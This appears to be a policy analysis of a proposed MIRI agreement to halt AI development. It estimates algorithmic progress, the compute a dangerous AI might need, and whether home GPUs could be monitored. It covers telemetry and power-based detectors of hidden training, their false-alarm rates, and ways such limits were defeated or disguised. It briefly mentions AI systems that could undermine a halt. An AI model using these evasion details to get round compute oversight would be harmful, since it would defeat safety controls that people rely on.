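*F* = (*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

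Here *γ* sets the relative importance of the two inputs and *σ* measures how easily one replaces the other. If *σ* is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, compute becomes a bottleneck. If it is close to 0, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more compute for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They got 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily. They then repeated the estimate using, instead of compute, the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models. This gave −0.10, which is effectively zero, meaning that labour can't replace experiments at all.

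The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the researchers, lacking better figures, assumed that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. The second version seems more realistic, because companies test ideas on large models before relying on them. It also seems to favor a ban, because governments can prevent large experiments.

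But a secret project during a halt would be looking for a way to build dangerous AI with the little compute it could hide, not trying to improve the largest models, so its experiments could be small too. If it wanted a method that works at 10^22 FLOP, sixteen hidden H100s could run one full-size experiment a week. Even if finding such a method requires experiments, a secret project may have enough compute to run the ones that threaten the agreement.

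### Data and open publication

Some of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran small experiments that separated improvements in models since GPT-2 from improvements in the text used to train them. The naive reading of their result is that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from collecting and filtering data. Epoch AI also thinks better data may explain most of the progress.

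A ban would have trouble stopping this kind of progress. Search engines and publishers routinely filter web pages for quality, and inspectors could easily confuse that work with filtering for AI training. People have already downloaded the good public datasets, just as they have downloaded open-weight models. But those datasets can give only a one-off gain, and a ban might still prevent much better ones.

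Publication is easier to restrict, and progress seems to depend on it heavily. Of the 17 discoveries that Peter Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, twelve came from outside the company. If journals, conferences and code-sharing sites stopped carrying such work, each group would have to rediscover what the others knew. Barnett's list probably exaggerates the importance of openness, because it could include only published discoveries. Even so, a ban on publication looks like the part of MIRI's plan most likely to slow steady progress, though it would do little about a single breakthrough that its discoverer kept secret.

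A halt would also slow progress from distillation, since developers would have no new, stronger models whose outputs they could use to train small ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the roughly threefold yearly fall in the cost of running a model at a given level of capability.

### How many people a ban would have to watch

MIRI's figure of 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies is a rough estimate. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. They raised this to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't publish enough information. For the smaller group that matters most, they cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to build a frontier model.

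Suppose one official can keep in touch with 50 researchers, a ratio invented for illustration. Watching 5,000 people would take 100 officials, which any large government could manage. Watching the 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take 1,400. That is still feasible, but many attendees are students or work on harmless applications, and officials would have to understand the work well enough to tell which of it is harmless. The sharing site Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025, one of the figures behind MIRI's estimate that millions of people have basic AI skills. Watching all 8 million would take 160,000 officials, and the government would then be monitoring a large part of the software industry.

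The ban therefore has to work without monitoring the largest group. Most people with basic skills couldn't invent a better training method, and most of those who could would obey the law. But monitoring only the smallest group wouldn't be enough, because it counts people who can run a very large training project, and others may find the methods that need less compute. Seven of the 36 discoveries in Peter Barnett's catalogue came from universities. The catalogue also includes work from Britain, Germany, Canada and Singapore, so an agreement between the United States and China would need other governments to enforce it too.

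### Precedents for secret research

Restricting nuclear research under the US Atomic Energy Act, MIRI's main precedent, was easier than banning AI research would be. Bomb-makers need scarce materials as well as knowledge, and when Congress passed the act in 1946, most of the knowledge was still inside a government project. Even so, information got out. The writer whose article on the hydrogen bomb led to the *Progressive* case in 1979 had worked largely from public sources, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

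The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use an invention described in a patent application. Scher and colleagues note that agencies have issued hundreds of these secrecy orders for cryptography. The orders affect only inventors who apply for a patent, which someone doing banned AI research wouldn't do. The act could still help when honest researchers stumble on something dangerous, a case the MIRI draft is meant to cover.

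In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA research that ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Scientists will evidently give up some work if they believe it is dangerous. But the biologists gave up only a narrow set of experiments in their field. MIRI would ask many AI researchers to abandon their speciality, possibly for decades, and plenty of them don't share its view of the danger.

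The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a more promising precedent. It tried to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 a year each to do something else would cost $2.5 billion a year, which is little compared with what companies spend on AI. This would probably keep most of the leading researchers out of secret projects, but it wouldn't deter people whom no government had thought to pay.

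### When AI systems do the research

MIRI's plan to track researchers works only while people do most of the research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence, but warned that inspectors might find it impossible to verify what people were using more capable models for.

A year later, AI systems do much of the leading laboratories' own research. Cunningham and colleagues examined whether this could make progress speed up by itself, without growth in staff or computing power. They calculated that it would if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since companies launched coding agents, though this figure appears to be rising.

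Below the threshold, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers or compute, because new ideas get harder to find. An effective halt would cut the supply of both. It would also stop most of the feedback, since nobody could legally train the stronger models that would do the next round of research. Using the models that existed when the halt began, a few people in a secret project might still do work that once took a large team, but the project couldn't count on ever-faster progress.

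Eth and Davidson (2025), however, think in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI able to do all the work of AI research could plausibly keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. A shortage of experiments would be an obstacle, but better algorithms would reduce the computing power each one needs. They warn that rules based on computing power could then quickly become outdated. Their argument concerns AI that can replace human researchers completely, so it is mainly a reason to start a halt before such AI exists. A later halt would have to contain systems that could themselves undermine it.

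Governments could probably control how people use models that companies host. AI companies already look for users who try to make biological weapons, and they could look for banned AI research too, though much of it would resemble ordinary programming. Open-weight models would be harder to control, because no company sees what someone asks a model on their own computer. A single RTX 5090 doesn't have enough memory for the largest of these models, but sixteen H100s can hold DeepSeek-V3. The draft would let anyone keep that many H100s without monitoring.

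If open-weight models become useful for AI research, enforcing the ban would require monitoring what people run on private machines, which the ban is supposed to make unnecessary. This monitoring could be needed even if the limit on training compute never fell. It would affect home computers as soon as they could run a good enough model, which may happen well before they could train one.

### What partial success would gain

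Nobody has measured algorithmic progress under a ban. Progress would slow to the 1.1-fold rate suggested by the work of Gundlach and colleagues only if the halt froze the size of training runs, prevented any major new discovery and stopped most improvements in data. About 1.5-fold seems a more reasonable hope, because many past discoveries took few resources, but that is a guess. The table shows how much time each rate would add before the draft's limit on unmonitored chips reached an RTX 5090 or, in the last column, the top gaming card of the day.

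| Yearly efficiency factor | Share of threefold progress stopped | Years until the limit reaches an RTX 5090 | Years added | Years added if top gaming cards get 1.3× faster each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | none | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5× | 63% | 10.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.1× | 91% | 45 | 41 | 8.9 |

Stopping about two-thirds of current progress would add less than seven years. That is enough for a short halt, but not for the decades MIRI thinks may be necessary. Stopping nine-tenths would add about four decades, but only if gaming cards also stopped improving. If they kept getting faster at the recent rate, the limit would reach the best card then available after about twelve years.

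## Whether dangerous AI could be built on a home computer at all

The limits in the MIRI draft would have to keep falling only as long as the compute needed to build a dangerous AI keeps falling. If there is a minimum amount of compute without which nobody could build one, however good their methods, the limits could stop there. If that minimum is more than a home computer can supply, the limits would never have to reach home computers. Otherwise, they eventually would if the halt lasted long enough.

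Nobody knows the minimum amount of compute needed to train a dangerous AI. The argument that it is low relies mostly on the human brain, while the argument that it is high is based on how today's methods perform in small training runs.

### What the brain suggests

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computation would be enough to do everything a brain can do, mainly by counting the brain's signals. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the whole brain needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He consulted more than 30 experts,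 and warns that neuroscientists don't agree on any of this.

An RTX 5090 running at half its theoretical speed performs about 10^14 FLOP per second. It could therefore run a human-level mind ten times faster than a person thinks if matching human speed takes 10^13 FLOP per second, but a thousand times slower if it takes 10^17.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for the low end in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thinks the brain handles at most 10^14 signals a second and that one FLOP is enough for each. He would then divide by about 100, because a program can do what the brain's learning method does without imitating nerve cells, though he admits he doesn't justify that number. He compares this with emulating the Super Nintendo, an old games console, in software. A near-perfect emulator needed a PC with a clock a thousand times faster than the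 console's, but people were already playing the same games on ordinary PCs in the 1990s with less exact emulators.

Byrnes settled on 10^14 FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed, three years after people widely know how to build such an AI. By human-level he means as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also expects that building one will take important new ideas, so his 75% is a guess about what will eventually be possible and gives little indication of when.

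Other estimates are much higher or much lower. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 3,000 RTX 5090s, five years after its first demonstration. Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, wouldn't be surprised if such an AI could eventually run on a home computer from 1995. But he thought that getting fairly close to that minimum might take a hundred or a thousand years. If so, even a minimum that low wouldn't undermine a thirty-year halt.

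In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects using comparisons with biology to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Readers discussed one such forecast in the comments, by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He expected that by 2030 a $1,000 personal computer would perform 10 trillion operations per second, his figure for a humanlike machine. A $999 RTX 5080 already performs more than ten times as many. Nobody has made an RTX 5080 as capable as a person, so either Moravec's figure was too low or the right software is missing. Byrnes's estimate could fail in the same two ways.

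### Memory and bandwidth

Carlsmith counts only operations, and he warns that a real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it. A graphics card can perform up to about a thousand low-precision operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so most of the chip sits idle unless the program reuses each number many times.

Byrnes first argued that this wouldn't matter because an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits, so the whole cortex would hold ten times as much. An RTX 4090, which reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, could read all of it a hundred times a second.

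A reader then reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes raised his ceiling to about 100 gigabytes but kept his headline probabilities. That much data wouldn't fit in the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory. A PC could keep the rest in its ordinary memory, but access would be much slower, which might prevent the AI from running at human speed.

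The memory requirement would be far larger, and well beyond a home computer, if an AI needed to store information for every synapse in a human brain. Byrnes lists this among the ways he might be wrong and estimates that it would take 10 to 100 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 300 to 3,000 RTX 5090s. Even the cluster of sixteen H100s that the draft permits has only about 1.3 terabytes.

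A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* made the related objection that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers, whereas the brain's activity is sparse, with most synapses silent at any moment. For illustration, a program that had to update all 10^14 synapses a hundred times a second, whether or not they were active, would need 10^16 operations per second, about a hundred times what an RTX 5090 can manage. A better program might skip the silent synapses, but today's cards are bad at that kind of work.

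### Running a mind and training one

So far this concerns running an existing AI, but training one usually takes far more computation. One of Carlsmith's examples is an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

If an AI could learn the way a person does, training it might take only as much computation as running a brain through childhood and early adulthood. The figures in the table are based on thirty years of learning, with 16-bit arithmetic on the RTX 5090, 8-bit arithmetic on the H100s, and all chips running at half their theoretical speed.

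| FLOP per second for a human-level mind | FLOP for thirty years of learning | Time on one RTX 5090 | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13, the low end of Carlsmith's range | 9.5 × 10^21 | 2.9 years | 7 days |
| 10^14, Byrnes's upper bound | 9.5 × 10^22 | 29 years | 69 days |
| 10^15, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough | 9.5 × 10^23 | 290 years | 1.9 years |
| 10^17, the high end of Carlsmith's range | 9.5 × 10^25 | 29,000 years | 190 years |

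One gaming PC could train such an AI in a few years only if the lowest estimate is right. Even if Byrnes is right that a gaming PC could run a human-level AI, a current gaming PC might need decades to train it from scratch. The sixteen H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored would finish the same training in about ten weeks.

Byrnes noticed that the ratio of computation used in training to computation used in working is very different for brains and current AI. Raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. For an AI that runs at 10^14 FLOP per second, a ratio of 300 million would mean about 10^30 FLOP of training, far more than anyone has ever used. Byrnes's only explanation for the difference was that different algorithms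 behave differently.

People learn from far less data than current models, as the MIRI drafters point out, but that is only weak evidence that someone could train a dangerous AI with little computation. Someone who heard and read 100,000 words a day, a generous assumption, would take in about 1.1 billion by the age of thirty. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on that much text would take less than 10^20 FLOP by the six-operations rule, or about a week on an RTX 5090. But the person's brain would have performed nearly 10^24 FLOP by that age on Carlsmith's central estimate, or almost 10^15 for every word. Much of that computation is used for seeing and moving, but people may well learn from little data partly because they do a great deal of computation on it.

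### Whether small training runs keep improving

The strongest evidence for a high floor is Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the most important improvements, such as the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger runs. In runs of about 10^15 FLOP, all the changes they tested, including the transformer, together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings had predicted a factor of 21.7, so someone who combines small published improvements should expect a smaller gain than the separate figures imply. Including rough published figures for three improvements they hadn't tested, among them better training data, brings the total to about 76-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, they suggest the gain may have been only 20-fold, less than Moore's law delivers in a decade.

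An RTX 5090 can do much larger runs than these, given enough time. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the savings Gundlach and colleagues report for 10^15 FLOP and for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives the transformer an advantage of about 250-fold for a year of training on the card. Home computers therefore already get most of the transformer's benefit. It is unclear whether the next improvement of that size will need even larger runs.

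*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind MIRI's threefold rate, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its researchers fitted curves to published models, allowing error to fall faster with compute as methods improved, and found that this explained very little of the progress. But newer models usually had both better methods and more compute, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues changed one thing at a time, which is a better way to find the cause, but they did so only in very small models.

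Cunningham and colleagues treat the finding as conclusive, which seems too strong for experiments that small. They do use it to describe what a floor would look like. In their extreme case, better algorithms improve an AI only as long as there is enough training compute to take advantage of them. Capability is then in effect

*C* = min(*A*, *T*)

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. A home computer with a fixed *T* would reach its ceiling and stay there no matter what anyone discovered.

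Real progress probably lies between that case and equal gains at every scale. Ho and colleagues explain this intermediate case with the formula they used to estimate the sixfold rate, *C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*. They assumed that better methods raise *b*, which helps every model equally. If better methods raise *k* instead, small runs still improve, but large ones improve more.

Computer chess has a longer record. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a 2016 program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, which means that efficiency at that level had improved about 1.2-fold a year. But he also found that the 1995 program could hardly reach the 2016 program's strength however much computing power it had. Small computers kept getting better at chess, but much more slowly than large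 ones. Another commenter noted that the 2016 program wouldn't fit in the memory of old enough machines.

All these records share a bias. The people who developed the methods expected faster computers every year, so they had good reason to prefer methods that would benefit from them. If a halt confined researchers to small machines, they might look for different methods. Byrnes thinks a start-up or university group could find a method that improves much faster with scale, and develop it on whatever hardware the group had. His *Foom & Doom 1* describes a small team reaching superintelligence with very little compute, a "brain in a box in a basement". Evidence about transformers can't rule that out, but nobody has shown that such a method exists.

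### Models people can already download

The owner of a home computer doesn't have to train a dangerous AI if they can download one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. The same amount of computation would take an RTX 5090 about 1,800 years. But Scher and colleagues intend for people to keep using existing AI.

The largest of these models don't fit on a gaming card, but Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 could run smaller models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Intelligence Index in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the Alibaba model takes up about 15 gigabytes, less than half of the card's memory.

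That comparison ends in August 2025, but newer scores suggest a similar lag. In February 2026, a hosted Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters, small enough for the same card, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level about ten months earlier. The Alibaba score's error range is 141 to 151, so the lag could easily be some months shorter or longer.

The best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap in scores was about 8 points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were separated by the same gap, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so the lag in months depends on how one measures it.

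Small models may also look better than they are, because developers often tune them to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Part of the difference may come from companies that host the open models poorly. If the same correction applied to models on gaming cards, they would be one to two years behind.

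If companies built a dangerous model and development continued, a model of similar ability might run on a gaming PC a year or two later. A halt that began before then would probably keep such a model off home computers for a while, since nobody could legally train it at the usual scale. If the halt began later, people would already have the dangerous model on their own machines, and a training limit could do nothing about that. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* points out that models small enough to run on a gaming PC are within reach of billions of people.

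People could also improve a model released before the halt. At first, the draft would let them use as much computing for this as an RTX 5090 can do in a year without permission, enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on about 18 billion more tokens. The card lacks the memory to adjust every parameter of such a model in the usual way, so its owner would have to change only a small part of it or accept much slower training.

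Post-training can greatly improve a model of this size. Epoch AI's table gives Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B a score of 26 on the Intelligence Index. DeepSeek trained a version of it on the outputs of its much larger R1 model, and that version scored 41. Most of the new ability came from R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Byrnes doubts that the cost of training from scratch matters much for governance. Even if only a few closely monitored companies could afford it, he expects someone to leak a finished model sooner or later, and fine-tuning that model would take far less compute. This argument is stronger than the one based on his estimate of the brain, because it doesn't depend on a new kind of AI. It holds only if someone builds a dangerous or nearly dangerous model before the halt, which the halt is meant to prevent.

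Pooling many private machines would also weaken any limit that applies to each machine separately.

### What would show where the floor is

Researchers could look for a floor by training the best model they can each year with 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, the amount an RTX 5090 supplies in a year, and testing it on new questions. They would have to keep the outputs of larger models out of the training data. If the scores levelled off well short of anything dangerous while larger runs kept improving, the floor for known methods would probably be above what a home computer can supply. If the small runs improved as fast as the large ones, there would be no sign of a floor at that level. The technical body in the MIRI draft could run this test, since it may already test models trained within the legal limits.

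Repeating the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues with newer methods and with runs of 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP would also help. If better data and reinforcement learning help small runs as much as large ones, the experiments' main finding would apply to a smaller share of current progress. It is easier to track how far models on gaming cards lag behind the best models. If the lag grew from one year to several while companies kept advancing, that would suggest small models were nearing their limits. During a halt, the best closed models would stop improving, so the useful evidence would be whether models on home computers caught up with them.

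The clearest evidence of a low floor would be a program that learned from about a billion words on one gaming PC and matched a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. No evidence could establish a high floor as clearly, because failed attempts only cover the methods people have tried. Carlsmith noticed in his work on the brain that it is similarly easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary. A coalition that stopped lowering its limits just above what a home computer can reach would be relying on nobody finding a better method.

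## Whether general-purpose computers could be monitored

If the limits fell to the level of a home computer, a coalition that wanted to continue the halt would have to enforce them there. It could control what people may buy, keep track of who owns which machine, watch from outside for signs of training, or install hardware or software on each computer to report or block forbidden work.

Most such schemes leave out home computers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a detailed system for checking training runs, but only on data-centre chips. Shavit calls policing people's use of their own computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He accepts that because his system leaves out other chips, including gaming cards, it can't reliably detect training runs below a certain size.

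Scher and colleagues rate eleven ways for a government to find AI chips inside its own borders. Here are eight of them, for clusters of different sizes:

| Method | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s | 16 H100s | 1 H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | very useful | very useful | very useful | – |
| Sales and supply records | very useful | somewhat | somewhat | – |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | somewhat | – |
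| Interviews and intelligence | very useful | very useful | somewhat | – |
| Satellites and aircraft | very useful | – | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | somewhat | – | – | – |
| Tracking through chip firmware | – | somewhat | somewhat | – |
| Whistleblowers | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | – |

They expect to register the largest clusters on the first day and those of 16 to 100 H100s within two years. Their timetable lists "Never" for a single H100. The last column is partly empty because the draft doesn't require anyone to find single chips, but many of these methods also depend on buildings, power lines or staff that a home computer doesn't have.

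### Factories and shops

Limiting what manufacturers may produce is the least intrusive option, because nobody has to inspect people's homes. It is also fairly practical. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could forbid these companies' customers to sell consumer cards above a certain speed. Gamers, film editors and scientists would have to use slower machines.

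This wouldn't affect the cards people already own. Peddie's *Global add-in board market* (2025) put shipments of PC graphics cards at 12.0 million for the third quarter of 2025, and his firm's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* put them at 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, roughly 48 million cards ship each year. The firm expects 193 million cards to be in use by 2030, so replacing them all would take about four years even if every buyer scrapped an old card. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the limit would fall 81-fold in that time. The sales figures are rough because they estimate cards shipped rather than sold, as PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) points out.

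Registering sales would let governments see who was accumulating chips. It takes about 76 RTX 5090s to match the computing power of 16 H100s, and a shop could easily report a customer who bought that many. Once the limit reached a single card, though, the register would include every owner and couldn't show which of them was training an AI. It would also have to track second-hand sales. Even data-centre chips are hard to track. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export rules.

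### Power, networks and informants

One H100 uses 700 watts. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them needs transmission lines that a satellite can see. An RTX 5090 uses up to 575 watts, so running it at full power for a year would take about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly half of what an average American household uses. An electricity company could notice the increase, but an electric car or a heater might cause a similar one. To tell these causes apart, someone would have to study detailed readings from everyone's meter, which also show when people are at home.

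Detailed readings can mislead even in a data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test for the regular rhythm of a training run in a power trace. Other repetitive programs can produce a similar rhythm, and so can permitted work such as running a finished model on a large batch of questions. On one data-centre chip, the card's power management added a regular signal whenever the load varied.

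Network monitoring would help against people who pool their machines, because chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data. In a data centre, inspectors could connect the chips with slow cables, so that the chips could run models but not train large ones together. A PC training a model alone has no such traffic and needs a connection only to download the training text. A year's worth of text for an RTX 5090 would be roughly a terabyte, about as much data as ten large games.

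The MIRI draft allows up to 20 "challenge" inspections a year in each country, at suspected sites that the country must open within 24 hours. Inspectors can recognise a data centre on sight, but a PC that is training an AI looks like any other PC, so they would have to search its programs and files, including those unrelated to AI. Domestic police would have to do most of these searches, since 20 inspections a year could not cover millions of homes.

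Building and running a data centre also involves researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. The draft offers such informants protection from retaliation and, if necessary, asylum. Someone working alone at home may have told nobody, so a government that relied on informants would have to ask people to report their own friends and family.

### Telling training from a game

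Most of these methods can detect a computer but can't show what it is doing. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers (matrices). Weather models and medical scanners also multiply matrices, and so do games, to work out where each object should appear on the screen. Many games now run neural networks too, for example to sharpen the picture. The chip does the same multiplications whatever they are for, so enforcing a rule against training requires some way to infer the purpose from the pattern of work.

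One possible sign of training is higher energy use. Training involves getting an output from the model and then working out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as getting the output. For the same amount of text, training therefore uses about three times as much energy as running the model.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector trained to recognise this pattern from nine simple readings, including power, temperature and memory use. NVIDIA cards from the last several generations already provide these readings, and collecting them doesn't reveal the user's files or measurably slow the machine. On nine kinds of chip, including the RTX 5080 and 5090, the detector was right 98.2% of the time. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the samples that weren't training.

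That is impressive for such crude readings, but the test is weak evidence about ordinary home use. Rahman and Tajdari's list of harmless work includes video processing, 3D rendering, scientific calculation and cryptocurrency mining, but no games. The detector caught nearly all deliberately disguised training on machines with several chips, but it missed more on machines with a single chip, like most home computers. The results also hold only if the owner can't falsify the readings.

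A stricter approach is to flag everything that isn't on a list of permitted work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one data-centre chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering users' questions. A program given only these recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained forbidden training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but a single alarm is too few to give a reliable rate.

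Checking a machine against recordings of its permitted jobs works well when there are only a few and the operator declares them in advance. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A home computer would have the same problem whenever its owner installed a new game. The list of permitted work would have to include every harmless program, and somebody would have to record each one on each kind of card.

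### The effect of a small error rate

Suppose a much better detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent machines it checks. The table compares home computers with an illustrative thousand large data centres. A thousand is a generous number, since that many centres with 10,000 H100s each would hold 10 million H100s. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 nuclear facilities. The last row uses Peddie's forecast of 3 billion graphics processors in 2029, from *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, which includes the modest ones built into ordinary PCs.

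| What the government monitors | Number | False alarms a year, one check each | False alarms a year, daily checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | 1,000 | 1 | 365 |
| One year's sales of graphics cards | 48 million | 48,000 | 18 million |
| All graphics cards in use | 193 million | 193,000 | 70 million |
| All PC graphics processors | 3 billion | 3 million | 1.1 billion |

The last row matters if the limit reaches ordinary laptops. Manufacturers shipped 57.6 million PC processors in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about 230 million a year.

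Checking gaming cards once a year would produce a manageable number of false alarms. If an official needed a day to clear each one, 193,000 alarms would require about 900 officials. Daily checks at the same error rate would require about 320,000 officials. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports an experiment in which a test raised 3 false alarms in a day across 2,000 runs without any training, a rate of 0.15%. At that rate, 193 million home cards would produce about 290,000 false alarms a day.

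Nearly all the people flagged would also be innocent, so officials who searched homes because of an alarm would almost always find someone playing a game or editing a film. If 100 of the 193 million owners were training illegally and the detector caught them all, one check a year would still produce about 1,900 false alarms for each real case.

The government could reduce this number by waiting for repeated alarms before acting. A training run on a PC might last months, whereas a game lasts hours, so even a detector set to raise few alarms would have many chances to catch it. If it had a 5% chance of catching the run each day, independent of other days, it would miss a 100-day run less than 1% of the time. But the days aren't independent, because a disguise that works one day will probably work the next, and a harmless program that triggers the alarm once will probably trigger it again.

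### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, NVIDIA tried to stop people from using its gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid them for doing a huge number of repetitive calculations. Miners were buying so many cards that gamers couldn't find any in the shops. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the software drivers for NVIDIA's new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. He conceded in the same post that the company's chips "are programmable" and that users constantly find new applications for them.

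The limit didn't last long. NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed it in some configurations, then withdrew the driver, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Removes Driver for Bypassing Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter in GeForce RTX 3060*. The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021) reported that the company extended the limit to more cards in May 2021. About a year later, outsiders had completely defeated it, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and a routine driver update removed the limit soon afterwards, according to Digital Trends.

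NVIDIA had an easier task than a government would have with AI training. It had to recognise one fixed, published calculation, whereas people can train an AI in many ways and keep inventing new ones. It also wrote the drivers itself, and a false alarm would only have slowed down someone's program. On the other hand, no law backed NVIDIA's limit, and miners could make money immediately by defeating it. A government could punish tampering with the cards, which would deter many people.

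NVIDIA's limit may also have done much of what the company wanted, which was to make the cards less attractive to miners for a while. A temporary effect like that would be less useful against AI training. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, halving the speed of every home computer would offset only seven or eight months of progress.

### Copy protection and trusted computing

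In 2002 the American senator Ernest Hollings introduced a bill with a similar restriction, the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act. It would have banned the sale of digital media devices without approved copy protection, and its definition of those devices included personal computers and much of their software. If the electronics and entertainment industries didn't agree on a standard, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have imposed one. Technology companies fought the bill, and Congress never voted on it.

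Congress and the FCC did adopt narrower mandates. Since 1992, American law has required digital audio recorders to block copies of copies, but Congress left out general-purpose computers, and people went on to copy music on those instead. In 2003 the FCC adopted a rule requiring digital television receivers to obey a marker that restricted copying. A federal court struck the rule down in 2005, before it took effect, because Congress hadn't given the FCC that power. Such laws were hard to pass when the aim was to protect film and music sales, but a government that feared human extinction would presumably try harder.

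Trusted computing was the computer industry's attempt to make PCs that outsiders could rely on. Its central idea is remote attestation, in which a computer proves to an outside party what software it is running. As the machine starts, a security chip records a digital fingerprint of each piece of software. The chip signs this record with a secret key that the owner can't read. The signed record is then sent to the outside party, who compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.

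Microsoft announced an ambitious version for Windows in 2002. Critics such as the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson warned that it would take control of PCs away from their owners, and Microsoft later gave up most of the plan. But the security chip became standard, and Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires one. People mostly use it to encrypt their disks and protect their passwords. Some employers and online games also use attestation to block machines with altered software, but owners can still use a blocked machine for everything else.

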